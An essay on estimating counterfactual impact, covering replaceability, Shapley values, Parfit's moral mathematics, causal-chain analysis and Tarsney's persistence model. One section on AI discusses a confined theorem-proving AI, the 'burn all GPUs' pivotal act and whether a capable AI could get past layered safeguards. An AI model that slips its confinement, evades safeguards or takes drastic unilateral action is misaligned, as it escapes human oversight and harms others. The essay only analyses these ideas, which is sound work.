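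Without the surgeon, the hospital might have found nobody at the same salary. If it had hired someone else, that person would have been its second choice and would probably have done the job less well. The second choice is also now free to do something useful elsewhere. Suppose the surgeon saves 100 lives, there was a 30 per cent chance that the post would have stayed empty, and the next candidate would have saved 80 lives. The baseline is 0.7 × 80 = 56 lives, so the surgeon adds 44. If the next candidate now takes another job and saves 30 people whom nobody else would have saved, that adds 0.7 × 30 = 21, for a total of 65. Different guesses could give a total of 10, or a negative total if the hospital misjudged the candidates.

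O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2014) argues in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* that a person who enters an industry can change how many jobs it has, by an amount that varies greatly between industries and types of job. What the displaced candidate does next also depends on their priorities. Someone who takes a post at a foundation may free a rival to work on causes that the new hire thinks are nearly worthless.

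Some people have used replaceability to excuse harmful work, arguing that someone else would do it if they didn't. Todd replies that even if replaceability halves a great harm, what remains is still a great harm, and that most non-consequentialist moral theories forbid such work anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them. 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a job's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful careers. Todd apologised, and worried that the idea had put people off useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

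The EA Forum entry on replaceability extends the idea to donations, where the question is whether someone else would have filled the charity's funding gap. *Shapley values* (Nuño Sempere, 2019) gives two examples. In the first, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bed nets. Without AMF, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on the same nets, but instead it spends that money on something half as valuable. AMF's difference, in dollars' worth of nets, is 1,000,000 − 500,000 + 250,000 = $750,000. In the second, AMF's commitment attracts $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, money that would otherwise have gone to something half as valuable. AMF's difference is then 1,000,000 + 400,000 − 200,000 = $1.2 million. Both results depend on what the other funder would have done without AMF. If an analyst assumed that the other funder would act the same either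 way, the result would be $1 million in both cases.

### When two funders pay for one project

The comparisons so far have each concerned one person's act, but the same method can give odd-looking results when several people act together. Suppose a project worth 100 units needs money from two funders and fails if either pulls out. Each funder's counterfactual difference is 100, although the whole project is worth only 100. Now suppose either funder's money would have been enough, and both pay. If one had kept the money, the project would still have gone ahead, so each makes a difference of 0. Calculus is a real example of the second case, since Newton and Leibniz invented it independently at about the same time.

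The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from co-operation, avoids both results. It is the average amount a participant adds on arrival, taken over every order in which the participants could arrive one at a time. When both funders are necessary, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100. When either is enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing. Each funder's average is 50 in both cases.

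The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a total among contributors that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total. People who contribute equally to every possible group get equal shares. Someone who never adds anything gets nothing. And if two projects are independent, a person's share of the pair is their share of one plus their share of the other. Sempere argues that these are good reasons to maximise one's Shapley value instead of one's counterfactual difference. If three equally good applicants want one job worth 100 units, each has a counterfactual difference of 0, while the Shapley value is 75 for the organisation and 8.3 for each applicant. If ten people each release a dangerous piece of software, and the first release does all the damage, each can say that the other nine would have caused it anyway, but their Shapley values divide the damage equally among them.

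Sempere's main argument concerns two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund project P, which needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. If both choose P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 units, more than the 10 from funding a separate project, but the total is 15 units instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for P and 10 for a separate project, so the donors would choose the better outcome by comparing Shapley values.

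### Parfit's five mistakes

Derek Parfit had argued against choosing actions by one's share of the credit long before, in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit (1984) imagines 100 miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them all by standing on a platform to raise a lift, and four are ready to do so. A fifth rescuer could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If she joins, her equal share of the credit is 100/5 = 20 lives, which is more than ten. But the miners will survive without her, so if she joins, she saves no additional miners and the ten other people die.

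In a second version, only four people can help, and all four are needed to save the 100 miners. One of them could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Her equal share of the miners is 25, so by that measure she should leave, even though the 100 miners would then die.

Parfit then tries to repair the share view by adjusting the fifth rescuer's share for her effect on the others' shares. In the first case, her arrival cuts each of the other four shares from 25 lives to 20. Subtracting those losses from her own share leaves 20 − (4 × 5) = 0. In the second case, her arrival raises each of the other three shares from 0 to 25. Adding those gains to her own share gives 25 + 75 = 100. In both cases, her adjusted share equals her counterfactual difference, so Parfit drops shares and tells her to choose the act that results in the most people being saved.

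The second mistake Parfit identifies is to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, yet it would be absurd to say that neither person acted wrongly. Parfit answers that they harm the man together, and he defines the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes Fred Astaire, even though the man would also have lived if Astaire and the two gunmen had all acted differently. The test doesn't always pick out one group. If five people stand on the miners' platform when four would be enough, any two of them could have caused the miners' deaths by staying away. Parfit adds that nobody has a moral reason to join a group they believe is already large enough.

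Other philosophers have disputed this part of the chapter. As *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) recounts, Jackson denies that consequentialists need to avoid the supposed mistake. Eggleston agrees with Parfit that it is a mistake, but thinks Parfit's reason makes mere participation morally important, which is hard to reconcile with his attack on shares. This dispute is about what makes an act wrong, so it doesn't change the counterfactual difference either shot makes, which is zero if the other gunman was certain to fire and hit.

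The remaining three mistakes are to ignore small chances, small effects and imperceptible effects when very many people are involved. Parfit puts the chance that one vote in a large marginal state decides an American presidential election at about one in 100 million. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit per person of that candidate winning, so voting is worthwhile if that average is more than half the burden of going to vote. To illustrate small effects, he describes someone who drives to work instead of taking the bus and delays 1,000 other people by two seconds each. Nobody minds two seconds, but the delays add up to 33 minutes. In his example of imperceptible effects, 1,000 torturers each press a button that worsens the pain of 1,000 victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they leave the victims in agony,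 so each torturer would be wrong to count an unnoticeable effect as zero.

### Credit and choice

The second mistake Parfit describes also explains what went wrong for Alice and Bob. If Bob is going to fund P, Alice does best by joining him, because she can get 15 units that way and only 10 by herself. If Bob is going to fund his separate project, Alice does best to fund hers. Both pairs of choices are stable, but funding P together is worse. Parfit says that people in this position should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and try to persuade the others. Alice and Bob can do that by comparing the totals, 20 and 15, without dividing either total between them.

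If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back, Alice should pay the rest. Someone who mechanically compared a share of 7.5 with a solo project worth 10 would leave P unfinished and lose 5 units. A defender of Shapley values can fairly reply that this misuses them. Bob's gift is already fixed, so Alice is the only person with a choice, and for one person the Shapley value and the counterfactual difference are the same.

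Shapley values also give the right answer in Parfit's second rescue, provided the calculation includes the 50 people whom the rescuer could save alone. In a quarter of the possible orders she arrives last and adds 100 lives, and in the rest she adds 50, so her value if she joins is 62.5, which is more than 50. In general, each person's Shapley value includes the total that everyone achieves, divided by the number of people. As long as what every smaller group could achieve stays fixed, the act that raises the total most therefore also raises that person's Shapley value most. But she could have compared the totals directly, so dividing them doesn't help her choose.

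Shapley values can also mislead someone who uses them to compare costs. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. The charity's counterfactual cost is 20 cents per vaccination. Its Shapley cost for the same reminders is 40 cents if the government counts as one participant and $2.20 if it counts as ten necessary agencies. Sempere's *Shapley Values II* (2020) adds the case of Peter Parasite, who hears of a good project and phones Anna Altruist, who does all the work and pays for it. If both the call and the work were necessary, Peter gets half the credit, the same as someone who had phoned Anna and then shared the work and expense equally.

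Adding up counterfactual differences can still count the same result more than once. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues that purely counterfactual reasoning leads people to take too much credit and damages co-operation. If a charity, the researchers who recommend it and a donor are all necessary to save one life, each can truthfully report saving a life, but adding up their reports gives three. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends the individual claims with the example of a debate won by two judges' votes to one, where the speaker and both of those judges were each necessary for the win. To find what a group achieved, we need a baseline that leaves out the whole group at once.

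A person deciding alone should use the expected counterfactual difference, allowing for how others would respond. Suppose two funders are considering a project worth 100 units, and one thinks the other will pay with probability p. Her payment adds an expected 100p units if both payments are necessary and 100(1 − p) if either is enough. When p is 70 per cent, these are 70 and 30 units, which she can compare with the best other use of her money. If either payment is enough, the expected value of hers is zero only when she is certain the other funder will pay. If each assumes that the other will pay, both may hold back and lose all 100 units.

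When the other choices are still open and the people involved can talk, they should compare joint plans and choose the best. Shapley values can then help them divide the cost, or the credit afterwards. Sempere applies this to a dilemma the charity evaluator GiveWell described in 2014. A donor planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell wanted SCI to receive about $6 million in total, while the donor favored up to $8 million. If GiveWell knew of the gift, it would recommend $1 million less from other donors, and SCI would get $6 million. If the donor kept quiet until the others had given, SCI would get $7 million.

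The donor and GiveWell could each gain by hiding their plans or waiting for the other to move. Sempere proposes that they split the gains from co-operating equally. If the donor had no good alternative, this means an extra $500,000 for SCI and $500,000 for GiveWell's preferred use of the money, which matches GiveWell's own solution. A donor with a better alternative should get more. Both sides have to be honest about what they would have done without a deal.

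## Writing out the chain, event by event

After choosing a measure and a baseline, the analyst writes down the events that connect the intervention to the final difference in value. The list starts with the direct effect, which is the change the intervention makes before anything else has to happen. At each later link, the analyst asks what now happens that would not have happened under the baseline, and whether it affects how the future turns out. If nothing new happens, or if the new events don't affect how the future turns out, the chain has rejoined the baseline.

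It helps to make a second list by starting from the final outcome and asking what would have to be true just before it, then before that, and so on back towards the present. If this backward list contains a condition that nothing on the forward list brings about, the intervention can't produce the outcome without help.

Kneale, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Chain Analysis in Systematic Reviews of International Development Interventions*, describe a case where the forward and backward lists can fail to connect. Farmer field schools bring neighbours together for a growing season to learn better methods, such as controlling pests with less spraying, by experimenting on nearby plots. On the forward list, farmers attend, learn the methods, use them and harvest more, and their neighbours may copy them. The backward list starts from a higher income, for which farmers must sell the extra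 crop, and to do that they must be able to reach a market. Nothing on the forward list gets them to one. This doesn't matter in a district with good roads and plenty of buyers, but in a remote district the school might raise yields without raising incomes.

### Asking why and asking how

Decision analysts move along a chain by asking two questions. They ask "why is that important?" to move towards the outcome, and "how can that be achieved?" to move back towards things people could do, as Cook, Burgman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Making Decisions for Policy and Practice*, a guide for conservationists.

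In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney gives the example of a pipeline. Following the authorised safety procedures helps to ensure sound construction, and a soundly built pipeline has fewer accidents. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths and less environmental damage. They also keep the pipeline running more of the time, which cuts repair costs and raises revenue. Keeney calls deaths, damage, costs and revenue "fundamental objectives", and compares plans only on these. Crediting a plan for both its safety procedures and the lives they save would count the same benefit twice.

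In *Objectives Step of PrOACT*, a set of slides for a course on managing natural resources, Thompson says to stop asking "why" when the only answer left is "just because". One exercise is set in a refuge where birdwatchers like to drive and where an endangered lizard benefits from controlled burning but often dies on roads. A manager who aimed only at better habitat might burn the right areas every year while the lizard population kept falling. In *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight*, a Swiss team of medical researchers also asked why each goal of care mattered, to separate intermediate goals from those people valued for their own sake.

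Following the chain further can also reveal more options. Keeney's 1992 book, also called *Value-Focused Thinking*, gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which could try to reduce carbon monoxide emissions, the gas's concentration in the air, people's exposure to it, or the harm it does to their health. An agency that cared only about emissions would not think of helping people avoid the worst air. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Keeney complains that people who design air-pollution standards have usually looked at parts per million and neglected health, visibility and jobs.

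Keeney advises ending the chain before an objective becomes so broad that most ways of affecting it lie outside the decision at hand. For example, someone choosing dinner ultimately cares about their quality of life, but most ways of improving that have nothing to do with dinner. This is sensible advice for a pollution regulator, who can stop at health, but someone who wants to know how a decision affects the long-run future also has to ask what healthier people will go on to change.

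Keeney cites research in which people facing an important decision typically listed only half of their relevant aims, and the aims they missed mattered as much to them as the ones they wrote down. People probably also leave out events when they write out a chain. Keeney recommends that each person write a list before the group meets, because people in a group tend to fixate on one another's ideas.

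### How evaluators draw the chain

People who evaluate aid programmes draw the chain as boxes and arrows in a diagram called a logic model. Kneale and colleagues advise them to start with the final outcome, work back through its preconditions to the intervention, and then write down the assumptions behind each arrow.

In 2010, Clasen and colleagues reviewed sanitation programmes meant to reduce diarrhoea, looking only at how many people fell ill. They found that safer disposal of human waste generally helped, but the studies differed too much to combine, and the review gave little idea why some programmes worked better than others. In 2017, De Buck and colleagues began their review with a chain of events and checked its middle links, including whether people used the latrines and stopped defecating in the open. Sanitation seemed to work best together with handwashing, and involving the community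 in the design helped, which is useful to someone planning a programme. The long-term effects remained unclear, so the evidence was better for the middle of the chain than for the end.

An arrow between two boxes can stand for different relationships. A phone or computer is necessary for using government services online, but it isn't sufficient, because the services may also need a law to support them. Some effects appear only above a threshold. A latrine may do little for its owner's health until enough neighbours use one too.

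Some chains of events lead to harm, and evaluators call these "dark logic". A review of women's self-help groups in poorer countries traced paths to economic and psychological empowerment, but also to stigma and domestic violence. An analyst who only works backwards from the intended outcome will miss the harmful paths, which is one reason to trace forwards from the intervention as well.

It is often unclear what should count as a link. Wiblin (2015), in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?*, suggests writing down only steps that are less than 99 per cent likely to happen, though he admits that the result still depends on which events you group into one step. He also notes that many plans have a bottleneck. A campaign to improve education policy, for example, must first get a law changed, and after that it may do good in many ways. Having many paths doesn't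 help if they all pass through something harmful. A plan might offer a dozen ways to improve humanity's forecasting, but all of them would do damage if better forecasting turned out to be bad for the world.

### Four chains about AI

Evaluators usually end the chain at health or income, but Yudkowsky's examples on Arbital continue it to the fate of civilisation. He expects superintelligence to determine most of the future's value, so he asks whether each link changes the chance that superintelligence turns out well.

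One example is an AI confined so tightly that it can only certify theorems. Its makers choose a statement in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the standard axioms of set theory. A simple program checks the proof and deletes it, and the makers learn only whether it was valid, so even a hostile AI could do very little. The direct effect is that people know which of their chosen statements are provable, and mathematics then advances faster than it otherwise would. But other developers keep building dangerous AI as before, and there is no obvious way to make an AI safe by knowing that a theorem is provable, so later events follow the baseline. Much of the difficulty in alignment theory is working out what to prove, and this AI can't help with that.

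*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* disputes this by listing possible uses. It aims to refute the claim that such a machine wouldn't help at all, and suggests that two or three of the uses might be practical with the systems people will build before AI progress becomes explosive. That may be right, but a machine can help somewhat without changing the outcome. Yudkowsky writes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, would make the machine a high priority if someone found a use that opened a direct path to success.

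He also lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, among the events that would not be pivotal. This looks right, because the proof wouldn't give anyone a way to make AI safe. But an AI that can find such a proof could be pivotal, because its owners might apply the same ability to alignment or to building a more powerful AI.

In another example, a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers money for "AI safety", and an applicant proposes a paper on whether driverless cars will put truckers out of work. This is a far easier subject than how to control something smarter than yourself. The direct effect is a paper. If the paper is good, governments may handle the job losses better and the economy may grow slightly faster. The applicant then argues that growth keeps countries friendly, and that friendly countries are better at avoiding an AI arms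 race. This argument fails for the same reason as the one for the wider highway. Truckers' jobs are only one of many influences on the world economy.

We find the problem sooner by working backwards from the outcome. For superintelligence to turn out well, its developers need a method for making it safe, and the time and will to use it. The paper gives them none of these. Even its direct effect is doubtful, because other academics would probably have written something similar without the grant.

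In Yudkowsky's example of a chain that does reach the end, an AI can build molecular machines but can't model human minds in any detail. Its operators tell it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. The baseline has no uploads, so the chain differs from it from this point on. The researchers can now do ten years of thinking in under nine hours. Their rivals think much more slowly, so they have time to check their work. This could plausibly make the difference between an AI that achieves almost all possible value and one that achieves almost none.

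The uploads might still fail to solve the problem, and other steps in the chain could fail too. The AI has to do what its operators meant, the copied minds have to stay sane, and the researchers have to finish before a rival does. One of the existential catastrophes on Yudkowsky's list starts in much the same way. People learn how the human brain works from a complete scan and quickly build a brain-like AI with bad goals. A team that wanted to upload researchers would have to trace both chains, because both start with scanning a brain.

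In the last example, driverless cars in many places malfunction at once and deliberately run over pedestrians. The deaths are terrible, but people mourn and carry on, and AI development continues on roughly its old course. Yudkowsky accepts that the disaster would influence later AI somewhat, but his verdict depends on that influence being small. If public anger led governments to ban advanced AI permanently, the chain would never rejoin the baseline, and the malfunction could be one of the most important events in history.

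### One input among many

These cases suggest a test that requires no numbers. At each link, the analyst asks whether the act is one input among many to a large pool, such as mathematics or economic growth, or the only source of something new. The answer can change along the chain, as it does for the theorem machine. Nobody else has such a machine, so at the first link it is the only source of something new, but its results then become one input among many to mathematics.

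Yudkowsky's examples of improving human intelligence show the same distinction by degrees. He doesn't count as pivotal an extremely expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of 5 IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very clever. A widely used gene therapy that raised everyone's IQ to at least 120 is borderline. It would greatly increase the number of able people, but the world already has many people at that level. Enhancement that made some people significantly smarter than anyone alive today could be pivotal, because the baseline contains nobody like them.

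Yudkowsky wants to find the acts that would do the most good for the effort, and he thinks a tiny addition to a huge pool is unlikely to be among them. The test doesn't imply that a small contribution is worth nothing, which would be one of the mistakes Parfit described.

But the test can mislead when the inputs can't replace one another. In a standard example from philosophy, which Kneale and colleagues repeat, a short circuit starts a house fire only if flammable material is nearby. The short circuit is one input among several, but without it the house would not have burned that night. Economic growth is different because when one industry does slightly worse, others can make up much of the loss. Before dismissing an act as one of many inputs, an analyst should ask how the total would change without it.

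### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to answer people who say that companies will build voice assistants, not general AI, because customers want voice assistants. Each card is a new AI system. Most are ordinary, but the red aces are good superintelligences and the black aces are bad ones. The dealer keeps going until an ace appears or some other card stops the deal. Companies may well build voice assistants first, but the deal continues because those are ordinary cards.

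If a shuffled deck has one red ace and nine black ones, the chance that the first ace is red is one in ten. Adding a hundred ordinary cards or dealing 1 per cent faster or slower doesn't change that chance. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, even though the deal would continue. Yudkowsky compares the uploaded researchers to this card. A joker that permanently kept every ace out of the game would also matter enormously, but it might be a bad card, since nobody would get the benefits of a good superintelligence.

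The comparison assumes that ordinary cards don't affect the aces, but real AI systems may well do so. A tool that helps researchers find dangerous flaws in other AIs could turn some black aces red, and slowing the deal would then also help by giving the researchers more time. Anyone who treats a development as an ordinary card should check that it doesn't change who builds the next systems or how carefully they do it.

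### Why the definition is strict

Yudkowsky deliberately keeps the word "pivotal" narrow, a practice that another Arbital article, *guarded definition*, explains with a story. Alice wants funding from an evolutionary biology programme to watch people shop in supermarkets. She argues that shoppers are part of nature, so their choices are a form of natural selection. Bob and his colleagues want a term for what happens to birds in the wild, so they start saying "ecologically natural selection". If Alice then insists that this term covers supermarkets too, Bob's group is again left without a separate term for what it studies. The article treats this as a serious discourtesy, though one reader thought that people stretch words more often from confusion.

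The meaning of "pivotal" has already changed in this way. People working on AI alignment used it for any event with an astronomically large effect, good or bad, but this left them without a clear word for the good ones. By late 2021 they used the word only for good events.

Yudkowsky warns of a bait and switch in which a funder hears that the fate of whole galaxies is at stake and ends up paying for a paper about driverless cars and truckers. This can happen even when the applicant is honest, since important problems often stay neglected because they are frightening to work on. Someone could spend years trying to describe an AI that rewrites itself while provably keeping its goals and get nowhere, but the paper on driverless cars will certainly get written. If arguments that rely on "friendliness between nations" are acceptable, nearly everyone can stop tracing consequences at a point that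 favours the work they already wanted to do. Yudkowsky adds that even if the hard problem proves too hard, the paper is the right choice only if no other neglected and feasible project would do more.

A strict definition can exclude very good acts, though, such as a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent. A project with a 1 per cent chance of making a red ace certain adds half a percentage point on average, half as much as the card. A funder who supported only attempts at pivotal acts would still pick the project. The card would easily pass the threshold that MacAskill and Assadi set for their "grand challenges".

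But Yudkowsky thinks analysts will rarely have solid numbers. Without them, the trucker paper's author can claim to add one percentage point almost as easily as someone with a real advance can, while a change on the scale of the uploads is harder to fake. The strict rule therefore rejects some good work to keep out a lot of bad work. Nobody knows how much of each there is, so it's hard to say whether this is a good trade. The rule seems most useful for deciding where to look first. If somebody produces a sound estimate of one percentage point, Yudkowsky's reasoning implies we should use the estimate and ignore the label.

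### Many actors and many layers

The phrase "pivotal act" also suggests that a single person or organisation has to carry it out alone. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) agrees that humanity needs a large change of course but thinks it safer for many institutions to bring it about together. His example is a far more secure internet, with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each set up part of it.

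Critch's objection to single acts begins with what happens before anyone acts. Yudkowsky had used "burn all GPUs", in which a lab uses its AI to destroy the chips that other labs need, as an example of an act strong enough to work. Critch argues that rivals of a lab with such a plan would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and would rush to carry out a plan of their own first. The lab would also need employees willing to wreck other companies' property and ignore national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether those employees might turn the AI against the lab. These effects might outweigh the benefit of the act or prevent it from happening, and an analyst who began the chain with the destruction of the chips would miss them.

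Yudkowsky replied that Critch's alternative sounded less alarming only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to join. Critch had asked readers to take the system's effectiveness for granted and admitted that the coordination would be very difficult, so Yudkowsky's reply doesn't answer Critch's point about frightened rivals. But Yudkowsky's request for the missing steps is fair, because a joint plan needs as much detail as a solo one, including how its members reach agreement and what they do about anyone who won't join.

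Joint plans are also where the many-inputs test is most likely to go wrong. If the network needs all ten states to install it, each state is one contributor among ten, but the whole benefit depends on each of them, as it did with the two funders who were both necessary. The analyst should first trace what the complete plan would achieve, then ask how much one state's decision affects the chance of completing it.

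Other critics doubt that safety usually comes from decisive acts. Most of a nuclear power plant's safety, for example, comes from layers of protection that stop one fault from causing another, though a heroic team of firefighters might save a failing plant. These critics suspect that AI could become safe in a similar way, perhaps without any single event that looks important, partly because developers will want systems that do what their users intend. Defenders of pivotal acts reply that superintelligence would be unlike anything before it, so experience with other complex systems is a poor guide. They also think that many plans that sound helpful would leave the world in danger even if people carried them all out.

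The two sides disagree about whether small improvements add up. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and each of fifty safeguards removes 5 per cent of whatever risk remains, the first raises the chance of a good outcome only from 50 to 52.5 per cent, and nobody would call it pivotal. All fifty together raise it to about 96 per cent. That figure holds only if each safeguard still removes its 5 per cent after the others have failed. If an AI capable enough to get past one could get past them all, adding more would hardly help.

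## Checking whether the effect lasts

Even if every link in the causal chain holds and the intervention changes the world as intended, the analyst still has to work out how long the change will last and when to stop tracing it.

### When the chain can end

There are two good places to stop tracing consequences. The first is where the world enters a state it will never leave, such as extinction with no successor, because nothing later can change the result. The second is where the futures with and without the intervention have become equally good in expectation, because their values from then on cancel when we subtract one from the other.

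The two futures can differ and still be equally good. An early draft of Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020) gives the example of shining a laser pointer into the sky. A billion years from now, some of the photons will be crossing a distant region of space that would otherwise lack them. This effect lasts almost for ever but doesn't make the future better or worse, so it has no long-run value to trace.

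An improvement can also have lasting value when no particular state of society lasts. In the final version of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney imagines that the quality of a society's moral values moves up or down at random, with equal probability. A campaign that raises it by one step raises its expected level by one step at every later time. This holds only if nothing pulls the society back towards the middle. If half of any gain disappears each century, one step up is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or two centuries of the original gain, and the analyst can stop tracing its effects after a few hundred years.

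Most plans to improve the long-run future try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Their effect lasts only if the better state lasts and the worse state would also have lasted without the plan. If campaigners persuade a government to ban a cruel practice, their effect ends if a later government lifts the ban, or once somebody else would have won the same ban.

### The view that most effects wash out

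Many people doubt that anything we do now will still matter in a thousand years. They expect later generations to undo some of our reforms, and think those generations would have made others even if we hadn't, so the future with our reforms and the future without them gradually become equally good. Philosophers call this "washing out". The idea dates back at least to 1903, when G. E. Moore wrote that nobody who weighs consequences rationally would rely on a forecast reaching beyond a few centuries.

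If an intervention's effects fade over time, an analyst can judge charities much as most people already do. Someone comparing a vitamin programme with a campaign for better government would add up each one's benefits over the next few decades and choose the one with the larger total. They could ignore the possibility that a child saved by the vitamins will change the course of history, because that effect would fade too.

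Doubts about persistence favour near-term work, unlike other doubts. If good effects fade within a century, a health charity loses little of its value, but a plan for the next million years loses nearly all of it. As Tarsney points out, a pessimist may think that outsiders rarely succeed in changing a society, or that people soon get used to improvements in their lives. Both are reasons to expect less from the charity as well as from the long-term plan.

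We might be unable to make a lasting difference because nothing within our power would last, or because some actions would last but we can't tell which. Tarsney finds the second much more plausible. Someone who knew the true odds of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them. That person would surely find some way to improve the far future. If Tarsney is right, research into which changes last could be very valuable.

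People who think the effects of our actions wash out over time usually make an exception for extinction. Forethought argues that they should then maximise the chance that a civilisation originating on Earth survives, which is a narrower aim than maxipok. That aim would give them no reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI that killed everyone could carry on a civilisation of its own. This follows only if the AI's values would also wash out, leaving its civilisation about as good in the end as ours would have been. Anyone who doubts that accepts that some effects other than extinction last.

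### Tarsney's model

To find out how quickly effects must fade before near-term work does more good, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first is public health in poor countries, where the money buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. He bases this on vitamin A supplements, which save a life for roughly $3,000, and counts each life saved as 30 years. The second is pandemic research, which makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the next 1,000 years. The model counts only the research's benefits after those 1,000 years.

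To estimate how much a million dollars could raise the chance of survival, Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, they could raise it by one percentage point. Humanity's working hours over that time come to about 10^16. A million dollars pays for 20,000 of them, or two trillionths of the total, so it raises the chance of survival by two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10^−14. Tarsney considers this assumption far too pessimistic, and chose it to put the long-term option at a disadvantage.

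The benefit then lasts until what he calls a nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first 1,000 years. One kind is a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation anyway. The other is the arrival of a replacement, such as a new intelligent species on Earth or settlers from another part of the universe, that would have filled the gap if humanity had died out. If such events happen at a constant rate r per year, the probability that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt). The expected value of the research is:

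p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

The integral adds up the value of every year after the first 1,000 until the last stars burn out, about 10^14 years later.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Added probability of surviving the first 1,000 years | 2 × 10^−14 |
| v_e | Value of civilisation on Earth each year | 6 billion years of healthy life |
| v_s | Value of each settled star each year | 300 million years of healthy life |
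| n(t) | Number of stars settled by year t | Settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light |
| r | Rate of nullifying events | Left open |

He also runs a version in which people never leave the solar system. This version drops the stars from the formula and ends the calculation after 500 million years, when the Sun may make Earth uninhabitable.

| Chance of a nullifying event each year | Average time until the first one | Value of research ÷ value of health spending, with space settlement | The same, on Earth only |
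|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

With space settlement, the research is the better option if r is below about 0.000135 a year, meaning the effect lasts more than about 7,400 years on average. Cutting r to a tenth can make the research 10,000 times as valuable, because settlers who have ten times as long can reach up to a thousand times as many stars and enjoy them for ten times as long.

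If people stay on Earth, the research is worth more than the health spending only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year, which means an average wait of more than 80 million years for a nullifying event. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving here might alone exceed that rate. Even if no nullifying event ever happened, the research would be worth only six times as much as the health spending. But these results depend on his pessimistic estimates. If the money buys 5,000 times as much safety and future life in the solar system is worth 100 times as much as life today, the research is worth more whenever r is below 0.6 per cent a year.

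Nobody knows what r is. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below one in 100 a year, and sees no clear reason to rule out one in 10^20. He also expects r to depend on the intervention. Later generations can reverse a reform of institutions or values, or achieve it themselves if we fail, much more easily than they can reverse an extinction, so the effects of such reforms would fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction.

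The model also assumes that a surviving civilisation stays good. If civilisations move between good and terrible conditions, one could survive for millions of years and its existence could still be worth about nothing on average. Tarsney takes this worry seriously but doubts that the good and bad periods would balance so exactly.

### How much depends on unlikely futures

An analyst who treats r as exactly one in 1,000 should choose the health spending in both versions, but that figure is a guess. Tarsney argues that, given how little we know, we should assign at least a one in 1,000 chance to large-scale space settlement and, if that happens, at least a one in 1,000 chance to r being one in a million or lower. These two small chances are enough to make the research worth 47 times as much as the health spending.

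Adding more unlikely possibilities makes the figure much larger. Tarsney gives a one in a million chance that settlers would surround each star with machines that use its energy to run 10^25 happy minds, and a one in 100 chance that they would travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light. The research is then worth at least 160 billion times as much as the health spending.

These results come from very improbable successes. In the calculation that gives 47, the research has to make the difference between survival and extinction, and both unlikely conditions have to hold. The chance that all of this happens is about one in 50 billion billion. Someone who refuses to act on chances that small would still choose the health spending. An anonymous reviewer thought the machines around stars and the fastest travel might each deserve a probability as low as 10^−1000, but Tarsney considers a probability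 that low overconfident.

But the long-term case doesn't have to depend on such small probabilities. One estimate Tarsney cites implies that $1 million reduces the risk of extinction by one in 10 million. If that is right, and a long, stable future in space is more likely than not, the research could be the better choice without relying on any probability much below one in 100 million. So the disagreement is about how small the probabilities are as well as how to treat them.

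### Survival has to last too

Preventing extinction this century achieves little if humanity dies out in the next one. David Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of longtermism, works through the consequences in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. (This r is a risk per century, unlike Tarsney's yearly rate.) Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The value of the future is the sum:

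v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

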